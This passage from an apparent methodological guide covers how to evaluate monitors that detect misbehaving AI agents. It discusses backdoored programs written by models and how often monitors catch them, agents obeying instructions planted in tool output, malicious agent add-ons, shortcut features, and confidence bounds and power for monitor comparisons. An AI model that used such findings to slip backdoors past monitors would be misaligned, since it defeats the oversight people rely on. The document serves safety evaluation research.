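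### Swapping the authors

If word counts mainly pick up who wrote a program, the floor should depend on whether the two classes have different authors. Debsarkar and Nahata tested this by having a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, write an honest and a backdoored program for each problem, then swapping one class at a time. The table gives the AUROCs on 99 problems where the backdoors worked by the dataset's definition. The last column is for a prompted Sonnet 5 monitor on 98 of those problems.

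| Honest programs by | Backdoored programs by | Word counts | Sonnet 5 monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | older models | 0.789 | 0.944 |
| people | Sonnet 5 | 0.953 | 0.755 |
| Sonnet 5 | older models | 0.905 | 0.966 |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0.749 | 0.819 |

Word counts do worst when one model wrote everything. But the original pairs in the first row also have different authors and score only slightly higher, so authorship can't explain everything. On a larger set of 623 problems, where almost none of Sonnet 5's backdoors worked, having Sonnet 5 write both classes lowered the floor from 0.865 to 0.750. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both classes, the floor fell from 0.856 to 0.534, close to chance. The prompts accounted for part of Sonnet 5's remaining signal, because asking for a backdoor led the model to lay out its programs differently. When Debsarkar and Nahata asked for the honest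 programs with almost the same prompt, Sonnet 5's floor fell further, to 0.641.

The monitor, by contrast, reacted mainly to the backdoors and barely to who had written the honest code. Replacing people's honest programs with Sonnet 5's raised its AUROC only from 0.944 to 0.966, a change no larger than the noise from scoring the same programs twice. Replacing the older models' backdoors with Sonnet 5's lowered it from 0.944 to 0.755. With Sonnet 5's backdoors, replacing the honest programs had a larger effect, raising AUROC from 0.755 to 0.819, perhaps because the monitor slightly favours code in its own style.

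Part of the drop to 0.755 came from invalid labels. The dataset counted a backdoor as working if the program's answer on the attacker's chosen input differed from an honest program's answer. Nobody had checked whether the problem's rules allowed that input, and any answer is acceptable on an input the rules forbid. In the standard test set, the attacker's only input was forbidden for 17 of the 172 backdoored programs, and another 7 programs failed a public test, so about one positive in seven was invalid.

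Removing those 24 programs changed the published monitors' AUROCs by a median of 0.01, but invalid labels distorted the comparison between attackers. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest programs, the Sonnet 5 monitor caught 77% of the older models' backdoors and 37% of Sonnet 5's, so Sonnet 5 looked like a far more dangerous attacker. On the 54 problems where both backdoors passed the checks, the monitor caught 78% of the older models' backdoors and 61% of Sonnet 5's, and the confidence interval for the difference almost included zero. Some of the change comes from using fewer problems, but 40 of Sonnet 5's 99 supposedly working backdoors had failed the checks, compared with 14 of the older models'.

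### Whether the monitor uses the shortcut

A high floor shows that a shortcut can predict the labels, but a given monitor may not use that shortcut. Debsarkar and Nahata say they have not shown that the published monitors do, and their evidence suggests that the Sonnet 5 monitor does not. On the pairs that Sonnet 5 wrote, the monitor's decisions were almost unrelated to those of the word-count classifier (a correlation of 0.04). Debsarkar and Nahata tested only two monitors, neither of them trained on the data, and a monitor trained on such pairs could well learn the shortcut.

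Researchers had the same argument earlier about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence did well on standard datasets, which suggested that the full models might be ignoring the first. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by editing the first sentence. The full models used it quite effectively and largely succeeded on examples where the one-sentence classifiers failed.

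An evaluator can run a similar experiment on a monitor by changing the suspect feature and keeping the rest of the run the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this with a tag that one benchmark puts around text from outside sources. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to block unsafe actions, blocked 74% of the safe steps that followed such a tag and 0.4% of the other safe steps. The two groups of steps also differ in other ways, so this gap alone is weak evidence that the tag caused the blocking. They therefore renamed the tag in 64 steps and queried the model three times on each version. With the tag renamed, the share of safe steps that Haiku blocked fell by about 17 percentage points, and it still blocked every unsafe step. Changing only the spacing made a difference of just 3 points.

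GPT-5.6 Luna had also blocked tagged safe steps about 10 points more often, but renaming the tag had no overall effect on its decisions. Without the edits, the evaluator would have suspected both models of relying on the tag's wording. Haiku's response to the renaming may still have been partly reasonable, because the new name made it more explicit that the text was untrusted.

### Tasks and tools that training and test data share

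A monitor trained on labelled runs can also score higher because of how the evaluator splits the data. If runs of the same task are in both the training and test sets, the monitor can learn which tasks or tools go with which label, and that knowledge doesn't help on new tasks.

In *MCPShield*, Zavrak (2026) measured how the way data is split affects scores for detecting attacks on agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The main dataset has 605 ordinary and 3,797 attacked runs of 80 tasks. Zavrak trained the same kind of neural network on two splits, one that divided the runs at random and one that kept all runs of each task together in training, validation or test. A version given only metadata (tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of each response) had an AUROC of 0.898 on the random split and 0.640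 on the task-disjoint one. A version given the text of the arguments and responses fell from 0.992 to 0.891. The exact gaps are uncertain because they rest on three random seeds, and scores on the task-disjoint split varied widely between seeds.

The text-based score of 0.891 may still be too high. All the attacked runs came from one language model, while the ordinary runs came from eight. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify that model among the ordinary runs, but could not rule out that the model's writing style raised the text-based score.

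When training and test data share tools, a lookup table can exploit the overlap without a neural network. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recorded the most common label for each tool in their training data and predicted that label whenever the tool appeared in a test step. The table's F1 was 0.901 when the training and test sets both included all four of the benchmark's domains, and 0.495 when they held out one whole domain at a time. Only 17.3% of the steps used a tool that also occurred in another domain, so the table had no entry for most steps in a held-out domain.

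A disjoint split keeps related examples from appearing in both the training and test sets, but it removes only the leaks that come from that relation. On *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting malicious add-ons for agents, a classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.965 on a random split. Its AUROC was still 0.957 when malicious examples with the same structure were all kept in the same set. Both sets also come from the same source, so a high test score may not carry over to other data. A detector can score 0.999 on one benchmark and near chance on another.

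Differences between tasks can raise the score of an untrained monitor too, if some tasks have more positives than others. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example from the prediction of agent failures, where a positive is a failed run. An agent attempts two tasks ten times each, and fails once on the easy task and nine times on the hard one. A predictor that never looks at the runs gives every run of the easy task a score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9. There are 10 failures and 10 successes, so 100 pairs. The predictor orders 81 correctly (a failure on the hard task against a success on the easy one), orders 1 incorrectly and ties the 18 pairs that come from a single task. Its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, yet within either task it is 0.5. In general,

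overall AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks

where w is the share of pairs whose two runs come from the same task. Here w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as tasks are added. In a corpus of 80,036 coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found it to be 0.00025. (They treated runs of one task by different models as separate tasks.) A predictor that knew only the past failure rate scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. Classifiers that read the first five turns of each run scored 0.686 overall but only 0.543 within tasks.

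An evaluator of misbehaviour monitors can report the within-task AUROC in the same way, as long as each task has both positives and negatives. If all her misbehaving runs come from one set of tasks and all her ordinary runs from another, w is 0 and she cannot compute the within-task AUROC.

### Reading a floor beside the monitor's score

The table gives the reading for each extreme combination.

| Floor | Monitor | Reading |
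|---|---|---|
| near chance | near 1 | None of the simple features tried explains the monitor's score. |
| near 1 | near 1 | The test cannot show whether the monitor recognises misbehaviour. |
| near 1 | much lower | The monitor makes little use of the shortcut, and may or may not recognise misbehaviour. |
| near chance | near chance | The runs may be hard, the monitor weak or the labels wrong. |

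If simple features score near chance, that is evidence only about the features the evaluator tried. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from language inference. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence failed on a set of "hard" examples, but adding a single word from the first sentence let a classifier solve 15% of them. A low score can still rule out an obvious explanation. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tests a method for finding the decisive mistake in a failed run. Always choosing the longest step is right only 8 to 20% of the time, 9 to 32 percentage points less often than the method, so step length cannot account for the method's results.

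Most cases fall between the extremes. Suppose the floor is 0.80 and the monitor scores 0.95. The difference of 0.15 doesn't measure the monitor's real ability, because the monitor may rely heavily on the shortcut or not at all. Comparing runs that are alike on the suspect feature is more informative. Demirkiran and Ernstberger divided a set of LinuxArena runs into four groups by average command length and computed AUROC within each group. The AUROC of command length fell from 0.905 overall to 0.607 within groups, while a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 0.896. That monitor was evidently using more than command length, but it may still have relied on another simple feature, the number of actions, which had an AUROC of 0.947 on the same runs before any grouping.

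### Repairing the data

If a classifier trained on word counts scores 0.98 on the evaluator's 200 runs, she can check which words have the largest weights. They may be traces of her simulator's instructions. If so, she can remove them from both classes. In Debsarkar and Nahata's data, deleting comments lowered the word-count classifier's score from 0.891 to 0.806.

She should also check each label against what the agent did. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found a serious labelling error in their own earlier experiment, which tested whether altered tool descriptions could lead agents to misuse their tools. The grading program could record a successful attack only when the description had been altered, and it could do so even if the agent had merely completed its authorised task. When they regraded 180 distinct requests by the actions the agents had executed, 58 supposed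 attacks or attempts turned out to be harmless. Only three transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained. A monitor tested on the old labels could have scored well by detecting the altered description, whatever the agent did next. To test whether a label measures behaviour, Ahmed and Abbas propose keeping the record of behaviour fixed, changing only the recorded experimental condition, and grading again to see whether the label stays the same.

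The choice of harmless examples must not depend on whether an attack succeeded, because this dependence let metadata predict the labels in the backdoor dataset. One solution is to include a positive and a negative example for every task. Task metadata is then identical in both classes, so a classifier that uses only that metadata scores exactly 0.5.

Finally, the same model should produce both classes, from prompts that differ only in the request to misbehave. Even then, simple features may still give the labels away. Debsarkar and Nahata studied five sets of agent runs in which the same three models had written both classes, and compared runs only within the same task. Character count alone was at chance in one set, but in the other four its AUROC was higher than with shuffled labels, and as high as 0.802. She therefore has to recompute the floors after every repair.

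## What a perfect score on a finite sample can prove

Suppose the evaluator has repaired her simulated runs until simple features score near chance, and her monitor still ranks all 100 misbehaving runs above all 100 ordinary ones. This result is more convincing, but it comes from only 200 runs, and the monitor might misrank some of the next 200 even if they came from the same simulator. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. Most of the usual methods for computing this interval fail when the measured AUROC is 1.

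### Why the usual intervals fail at 1

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for the standard error of AUROC that is still in use. For an AUROC of A, with P positives and N negatives, it is

SE = √([A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (P × N))

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. The formula includes them because pairs that share a run are not independent. For example, a single negative with a very high score can outrank dozens of positives. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A).

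The usual 95% interval is A ± 1.96 × SE. With 100 runs in each class and an AUROC of 0.99, the standard error is 0.0071 and the interval runs from 0.976 to 1.004, although no AUROC can exceed 1. With an AUROC of exactly 1, Q₁ and Q₂ are also 1 and every term in the formula is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the interval contains only 1.

The bootstrap fails in the same way, giving an interval with no width. It resamples the evaluator's runs many times with replacement and records how much AUROC varies between resamples. But every positive in her sample scores above every negative, and resampling only repeats or omits runs, so every resample has an AUROC of 1.

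The manual page for the *ci* function in pROC, a widely used R package, describes the zero-width interval for a perfect curve as misleading, both for the bootstrap and for DeLong's method, which estimates the variance from how each run ranks against the other class. pROC also prints a warning when a user requests an interval for such a curve. Anderson (2009), in *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, reported that Stata had given an area of 1 on 109 observations an interval of 0.0002 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate itself. The suggested workaround treated the observations as 109 independent successes, which gives a lower limit of 0.967. That limit is still too optimistic, because AUROC is computed from pairs and 109 observations can form at most 54 pairs that share no observation.

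Some common confidence intervals for AUROC become unreliable even before the score reaches 1. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated medical tests to compare ten kinds of interval. With 20 diseased people, 20 healthy people and a true AUROC of 0.9, three common symmetric intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. An interval computed on a logit scale, which stretches the region near 1 so that the limits stay below 1, did much better. But the logit of 1 is infinite, so that interval can't be computed for a perfect score.

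A few of the ten methods do return an interval when the measured AUROC is 1, but their lower limits differ. For 200 runs, the Wilson interval, which treats AUROC as a simple proportion of 200 trials, has a lower limit of 0.981. One of Kottas and colleagues' own intervals, which includes a correction for small samples, has a lower limit of 0.9975. Their simulations can't show which is better for a perfect score, because they covered true AUROCs only up to 0.91.

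### A lower bound from separate pairs

Hanley and McNeil recommend an exact, asymmetric interval when very few misranked pairs are expected. To compute one when the sample AUROC is 1, the evaluator can match each positive with a different negative, without looking at the scores. This gives 100 pairs that share no runs. If the runs are independent, so are the pairs, and the monitor ranks each pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUROC. The chance that it ranks all 100 correctly is AUROC¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when the true AUROC is 0.05^(1/100) = 0.970, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true AUROC is at least 0.970. The bound is one-sided because a perfect score is not evidence against values near 1.

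*What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* (Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a blood test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test measured the activity of ten genes and perfectly separated 28 patients from 25 healthy volunteers. A Wilson interval over all 700 patient-volunteer pairs would have run from 0.995 to 1, but Kolev and colleagues rejected it because the pairs came from only 53 people. Using 25 separate pairs, they reported a lower limit of 0.887. Treating the evaluator's 10,000 pairs as independent would similarly give her a lower limit of 0.9996, which is too high.

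Kolev and colleagues' bound cannot be improved without an assumption about the scores, even though it uses only 100 of the 10,000 pairs and they call it conservative. Suppose a monitor scores 2.95% of misbehaving runs below every ordinary run, perhaps because it doesn't recognise one kind of sabotage, and ranks all the others perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.970, but 5% of samples with 100 positives would include none of the runs it misses and would look exactly like the evaluator's sample. If the monitor misses 2.5% of misbehaving runs instead, its true AUROC is 0.975 and 8% of samples are perfect. Both the Wilson interval and the corrected interval would exclude the true value in all of those samples.

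If she assumed instead that scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal spread, her lower bound on AUROC would rise from 0.970 to 0.998, because a class separation of 4.1 standard deviations would produce a perfect sample of this size about 5% of the time. The increase comes entirely from that assumption, which excludes the possibility of a rare type of misbehaviour that the monitor fails to detect. The lower figure is more suitable for anyone worried about that possibility.

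### Bounding the false-positive rate after no false alarms

A user of the monitor will care more about the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold than about AUROC. Call the true rate f. An ordinary run raises no alarm with probability 1 − f, so n independent ordinary runs all pass without an alarm with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If f were 5%, 100 runs would produce no alarms only 0.6% of the time, so the evaluator's clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If f were 1%, it would happen 37% of the time, so she can't rule that out. The 95% upper bound is the value of f for which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

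f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. For 100 clean negatives, the exact bound is 2.95%. The same calculation for her 100 positives gives an upper limit of 2.95% on the miss rate. If she wants 95% confidence that both limits hold at once, she can assign half of the permitted 5% error to each, which raises both limits to 3.62%.

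She placed her threshold in the gap between the classes after seeing the scores, which guaranteed a clean result on these runs. The bound still holds, because of a standard result that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses. If the threshold is the highest score among n independent negatives, and only a run scoring above it raises an alarm, the 95% bound on the false alarm rate is also 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Moving the threshold higher can only reduce that rate. This assumes she fixed the monitor beforehand. If she rewrote its prompt until these 100 negatives stopped raising alarms, she needs new negatives for the bound.

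Gao's version also covers thresholds that allow some false alarms. With 100 negatives, the bound is 4.66% if the threshold is the second-highest negative score and 8.92% if it is the fifth-highest. So a single false alarm among the evaluator's ordinary runs would have raised her bound from 2.95% to 4.66%.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below f, a test needs at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f) independent negatives with no alarm. The last column gives the number needed if the test allows one alarm.

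| False-positive rate to certify | Negatives needed if none raises an alarm | Negatives needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Her 100 negatives are enough to certify a false alarm rate below 5%, but she would need about 300 to certify one below 1%. A company whose agents complete many thousands of runs a day may need a rate well below 1%, since its reviewers have to read every false alarm.

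These are the minimum numbers of negatives, and a good monitor can easily fail a test that uses them. A monitor whose true false-alarm rate is half the target has only about a 22% chance of raising no alarms, and one whose rate is a tenth of the target still fails about a quarter of the time. It is therefore sensible to plan for more negatives and allow a few alarms, but the evaluator has to decide this before scoring the runs. If she plans for 59 clean negatives, gets an alarm and then extends the test to 93, the monitor has had two chances to pass, and the risk of certifying a bad one is above 5%.

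### Counting independent runs

All of these bounds depend on the negatives being independent, and simulated runs often are not. Suppose the evaluator's 100 ordinary runs came from 20 task templates, each run five times with different random seeds. If a template contains something the monitor wrongly flags, such as a legitimate request to delete files, all five of its runs may raise an alarm. In the extreme case, runs from the same template always get the same score, and she has 20 independent pieces of evidence instead of 100. The bound on her false-positive rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%, nearly five times as high as 2.95%. If her positives also came from 20 templates of their own, her lower bound on AUROC would fall from 0.970 to 0.861.

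The right bound may lie between 2.95% and 13.9%, because runs of one template can differ in important ways. She can't determine where from the alarms, since none of her ordinary runs raised one. The bound based on templates holds however strongly the runs within a template resemble each other.

Gao's experiments show how much a large dataset can shrink when counted this way. Gao studied monitors that read a model's internal activations instead of its transcript. In one test, on a benchmark of browser agents, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would fail its task. The test set contained 2,237 scored steps but only 28 templates that supplied negatives. Gao had 23 such templates for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 needed to certify even a 10% false-positive rate. The procedure therefore set no usable threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, which Gao did not count as a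 false-positive rate of zero.

The evaluator also has to count the unit that an alarm sends to review. If a monitor scores every step but one alarm sends the whole run to a reviewer, that unit is the run. Gao calculates that a false-positive rate of 5% per step becomes 40% per run with ten independent steps and 64% with twenty.

The same rule applies to the bootstrap when a monitor makes some errors. Suppose a second monitor raises false alarms on all five runs of each of two templates and on none of the other 90 runs, so its false-positive rate is 10%. Resampling single runs gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 16%. Resampling whole templates, with their five runs kept together, gives roughly 0% to 25%. The second interval is the one to report, because only two of the 20 templates produced false alarms, and a new set of 20 could easily contain none or five such templates. Veterinary researchers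 face the same problem when they test an animal several times. According to *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, the ordinary bootstrap ignores the correlation between repeated observations, so its intervals can miss the true AUROC too often.

Resampling by template can't measure the uncertainty in a perfect score, because every resample also has an AUROC of 1. The evaluator still needs the exact bounds, with n equal to the number of templates. If tasks share a template, or templates share a scenario, she should count the broadest groups whose members are likely to succeed or fail together.

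### What a million more simulated runs would show

When a bound is loose, an evaluator can easily generate more simulated runs, which helps in some ways. If the scores of the two classes overlap slightly, a larger sample will eventually contain some misranked pairs, which let her estimate the monitor's error rate on her simulator. New templates help more than new seeds, because a million runs of the same 20 templates still give her evidence about only those 20.

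But the bounds apply only to runs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose the numerical simulator adds 4 to every misbehaving agent's reading. A million simulated runs in each class would then give the monitor's AUROC on such runs, which is 0.998, with an error of about 0.0001. If real misbehaviour shifts the reading by only 1, the AUROC on real runs is 0.76, and adding more runs from that simulator would not correct the estimate.

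A valid bound on the false-positive rate can mislead when the negatives in the sample differ from those the test will face in use. At a threshold fixed in advance, Kolev and colleagues' sepsis test gave no false positives among 25 healthy volunteers, which puts the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate at 11.3%. But doctors need to tell sepsis from other serious illness. When the researchers refitted the test by the same procedure and applied it to 75 intensive-care patients without an infection, it classified 70 of them as septic, a false-positive rate of 93%. The refitted versions differed somewhat from the original, but the main difference was that the negatives were now seriously ill. Testing many more healthy volunteers would have lowered the bound without changing the result in intensive care.

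Much smaller changes can also invalidate a bound. In another of Gao's experiments, an activation monitor predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Gao set the threshold on 100 independent cases, with a 95% upper bound of 8.92% on the false alarm rate. On the test set, 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) raised false alarms. If the two sets had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%. Both sets came from the same benchmark and agent, and differed mainly in their user tasks. A simulator probably differs more than that from a company's real work, and a larger sample from the simulator doesn't measure the difference.

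### Why beating chance is too easy

Some evaluators run a permutation test on the monitor's score, using the same label shuffling as for floors. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the monitor. A perfect score almost always passes this test. There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to label 100 of 200 runs as positive, and only one gives the positives the 100 highest scores. With five positives and five negatives, a perfect ranking has a p-value of 1/252, or 0.004. Ten runs are therefore enough to reject chance, even though the lower bound on AUROC from five separate pairs is only 0.55.

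The evaluator wants to know whether her test required any skill. The tiny p-value doesn't show this, because a word count that ranked all 200 runs correctly would have had the same p-value as an excellent monitor. The p-value is only evidence that the monitor wasn't guessing, which nobody seriously suspected.

Kolev and colleagues checked their AUROC of 1 in two ways. First, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times, selecting genes and fitting the model again each time. No shuffle reached 1, so the p-value was 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 shuffles can give. They then kept the true labels and replaced their ten chosen genes with ten random ones, 2,000 times. The random sets averaged 0.960, and 12.5% of them also reached 1. Sepsis changes so much in the blood that 83% of the measured genes differed between patients and healthy volunteers, so the choice of genes hardly mattered. Age and sex alone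 gave an AUROC of 0.884. Shuffling the labels could not show how easy the comparison was, but the random genes did, because they tested a cruder method on the same task.

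## Testing whether the evaluation could tell a better monitor from a worse one

The evaluator wants to compare her monitor with another one, perhaps a cheaper model or last year's version. If she scores both on the same runs and finds no difference, the monitors may be about equally good, or her test may be too weak to show which is better. To interpret that result, she needs to know the test's statistical power, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists.

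Power, the probability that an evaluation detects a real difference between monitors, is easy to confuse with the true-positive rate, the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches. Power often falls as the true-positive rate rises, because monitors that catch nearly everything make few mistakes to compare.

Comparing two monitors also takes more data than putting a limit on one monitor's errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about tests that try to provoke harmful answers from language models. It simulated eight such tests to see how often each would detect that a new model gives half as many harmful answers as an old one. When the old model's rate of harmful answers was 1%, this detection rate, called power, ranged from 15% for a test with 250 prompts to 59% for one with 2,100. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per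 model. When the old model's rate was 8%, half of the tests were large enough to reach 80% power.

### Calculating power before the test

The evaluator first chooses the smallest difference between monitors that would change her decision. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs and misbehave in 2% of them, or 200 runs. If one monitor misses six more of those 200 runs than another, and six is too many, her test must be able to detect a difference of 3 percentage points in the share of misbehaving runs caught.

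Next she models the scores by assuming a class separation for each monitor and a correlation between the two monitors' scores, since some runs are probably hard for both. She then draws scores for the planned number of positives and negatives, applies the planned statistical test, and repeats this several thousand times. Power is the share of these simulated evaluations in which the difference is significant, usually meaning a p-value below 0.05. For simple designs she can calculate power exactly.

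She should do this before she sees any results, while she can still change the design. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups fairly, uses 50 pairs of prompts because its power analysis found that 30 would reveal only flagrant bias in what a model refuses to answer. For single subject areas, with 30 to 40 pairs each, it gives estimates with intervals and no significance test. Someone who decides what to test after seeing the data may be tempted to test only the areas that look interesting.

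### Two monitors on the same 100 positives

Suppose two monitors read the same 100 positives, each with a fixed alarm threshold. McNemar's test uses only the positives on which they disagree, because a run that both catch or both miss gives no information about which is better. If the monitors have equal true-positive rates, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With n disagreements, of which the less successful monitor wins k, the exact two-sided p-value is

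p = 2 × (number of ways to get k or fewer heads in n tosses) ÷ 2ⁿ

(If the two monitors win equally often, p is 1.)

In the simplest case, the better monitor catches everything the worse one catches, so k is 0 and p = 2/2ⁿ. Five disagreements give p = 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so the test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance, and if there are exactly six, they must all favor the same monitor.

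Suppose the worse monitor truly misses 3% more of the positives. Among 100 positives, the monitors will disagree on three on average, and the probability of six or more disagreements, which is the test's power, is only 8%. On harder runs, the same two monitors might differ by 15%, which would raise the power above 99%. The table gives the power for other differences and the number of positives needed for 80% power.

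| Extra positives that the worse monitor misses | Power with 100 positives | Positives needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 790 |
| 3% | 8% | 263 |
| 5% | 38% | 157 |
| 10% | 94% | 78 |
| 15% | 99.8% | 52 |

If some disagreements favor the worse monitor, the evaluator needs more disagreements in total. When the worse monitor wins one, the better monitor must win eight (p = 0.039), because seven to one gives p = 0.070.

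Some of this difficulty arises because the exact test is very conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. A test at the 5% level may wrongly find a difference up to 5% of the time, but the exact version did so only 2.0% of the time on average. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from p. Its false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. With the mid-p version, five disagreements in one direction are enough for a significant result (p = 0.031), and power for a 3% difference rises from 8% to 18%, which is still far too low to rely on.

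The monitor already in use also limits what the evaluator can find. If it misses four of the 100 positives, a flawless replacement can be right in only four disagreements, so the exact p-value cannot fall below 0.125. If it misses none, no replacement can do better on these positives. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) describes this problem in an experiment on AI agents with 60 tasks per benchmark. Six disagreements out of 60 are 10 percentage points, which is more than the largest improvement a correct method could have made. The experiment had a 7.9% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 points.

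*Consistency Is Not Correction* uses "minimum detectable effect" to mean the smallest observed difference that can be statistically significant, which is 10 points. If the true difference were 10 points and all disagreements went one way, a test on 60 tasks would detect it only 56% of the time. Other researchers use the term for the true difference that a test detects with 80% power, which here is about 13 points. Reports that quote a minimum detectable effect should state which definition they use.

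*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the 80% definition and gives an approximate formula:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √(share of cases on which the two systems disagree ÷ number of cases)

The study examined systems that answer questions about long videos. With 200 questions, the smallest differences it could detect between ways of choosing video frames were 8 to 10 points, while other papers report improvements of 1 to 5 points. For two monitors that disagree on 20% of 100 positives, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 12.5 points. For two that disagree on 3%, it gives 4.9 points, but these monitors can differ by at most 3 points, so no true difference between them is detectable with 80% power. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so the exact calculation is safer near the ceiling, where disagreements are few.

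Running both monitors on the same positives is still much better than giving each its own set. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated how many test questions were needed to separate each of 40 pairs of language models. The paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as a formula for separate samples would require. Like the earlier confidence bounds, all these calculations assume independent runs. If the 100 positives come from 20 templates, the evaluator may have much less power than the table suggests.

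### What a tie between monitors shows

Suppose one monitor catches all 100 positives, the other catches 97, and the test finds no significant difference. The evaluator cannot conclude that the monitors are equally good, because a true difference of 3 percentage points would usually produce a non-significant result. She cannot conclude it if both catch all 100, either.

To claim that two monitors perform equally well, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. She first chooses a margin, the largest difference she is willing to ignore. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One test must reject the possibility that the first monitor is better by at least the margin, and the other must reject the possibility that the second monitor is better by at least the margin. If she has too little data, the tests fail to reject these possibilities and she cannot claim equivalence.

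Showing equivalence often takes a large sample. Suppose two equally good monitors disagree on 5% of positives, half in each direction, and her margin is 2 percentage points. By a normal approximation, she needs about 1,070 positives to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same standard to claims that shrinking a language model leaves its accuracy unchanged. It calculates how many test questions TOST would need for a 2-point margin, or for the margin stated in the claim, and labels claims based on fewer questions "underpowered for its own assertion". A claim with this label may still be true, because the label describes only the strength of the evidence.

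If the monitors agree on all of 100 positives, their true disagreement rate is below 2.95% with 95% confidence, by the rule for clean samples. Their true-positive rates can't differ by more than this disagreement rate, so they are within 2.95 percentage points of each other. Establishing a 2-point margin would take 149 positives without a disagreement, and a 1-point margin would take 299.

Even then, she has shown only that the monitors are equivalent on runs like these. Two monitors that both catch nearly every easy positive may differ by 15 points on harder ones, so a tie at the ceiling is not evidence that they are equally good at recognising misbehaviour in general.

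### DeLong's test for two AUROCs

McNemar's test compares monitors at fixed thresholds. To compare their AUROCs on the same runs, researchers often use DeLong's test, which divides the difference in AUROC by an estimate of its standard error.

For each positive, the evaluator calculates the share of negatives that it outscores under monitor A, does the same under monitor B, and subtracts the second share from the first. The average of these differences over all positives is the difference in AUROC. For each negative, she calculates the share of positives that outscore it under each monitor and subtracts again. With P positives and N negatives, the standard error is

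SE = √(variance of the differences among positives ÷ P + variance of the differences among negatives ÷ N)

If the AUROC difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0, the two-sided p-value is below 0.05. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) presents the test in terms of the covariance between the two AUROCs, which gives the same result. Subtracting run by run accounts for both monitors reading the same runs. If the monitors make the same mistakes, most differences are close to 0 and the standard error is small.

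The test assumes that both monitors are fixed and that the test runs are an independent random sample, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains for medical models. Adjusting one monitor's prompt on these 200 runs breaks the first assumption and gives that monitor an unfair advantage.

Near the ceiling, DeLong's test can also make weak evidence look significant. Suppose monitor A ranks all 100 positives above all 100 negatives, while monitor B does the same except that it scores three positives below every negative. Monitor B's AUROC is 0.97, which is 0.03 below monitor A's. The share of negatives ranked below a given positive differs between the monitors by 1 for those three positives and by 0 for the other 97. The share of positives ranked above a given negative differs by 0.03 for every negative, so the negatives add nothing to the variance. The standard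 error is 0.017, so the AUROC difference is 1.75 standard errors, with p = 0.08. If monitor B misplaces a fourth positive in the same way, p falls to 0.042. Yet if both monitors have thresholds that allow no false alarms, the exact McNemar test on the same four disagreements gives p = 0.125. DeLong's p-value comes from a normal approximation, which is unreliable when the result depends on only four runs.

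The test can't compare two monitors when both AUROCs are 1, because the estimated standard error is then 0, as it is for a single perfect score. *Package {pROC}*, the manual for the pROC software, says that the software's DeLong, bootstrap and Venkatraman tests all give a p-value of 1 in this case. It calls this result misleading because the true variances are not 0. A reader might mistake p = 1 for the strongest possible evidence that the two monitors are equal.

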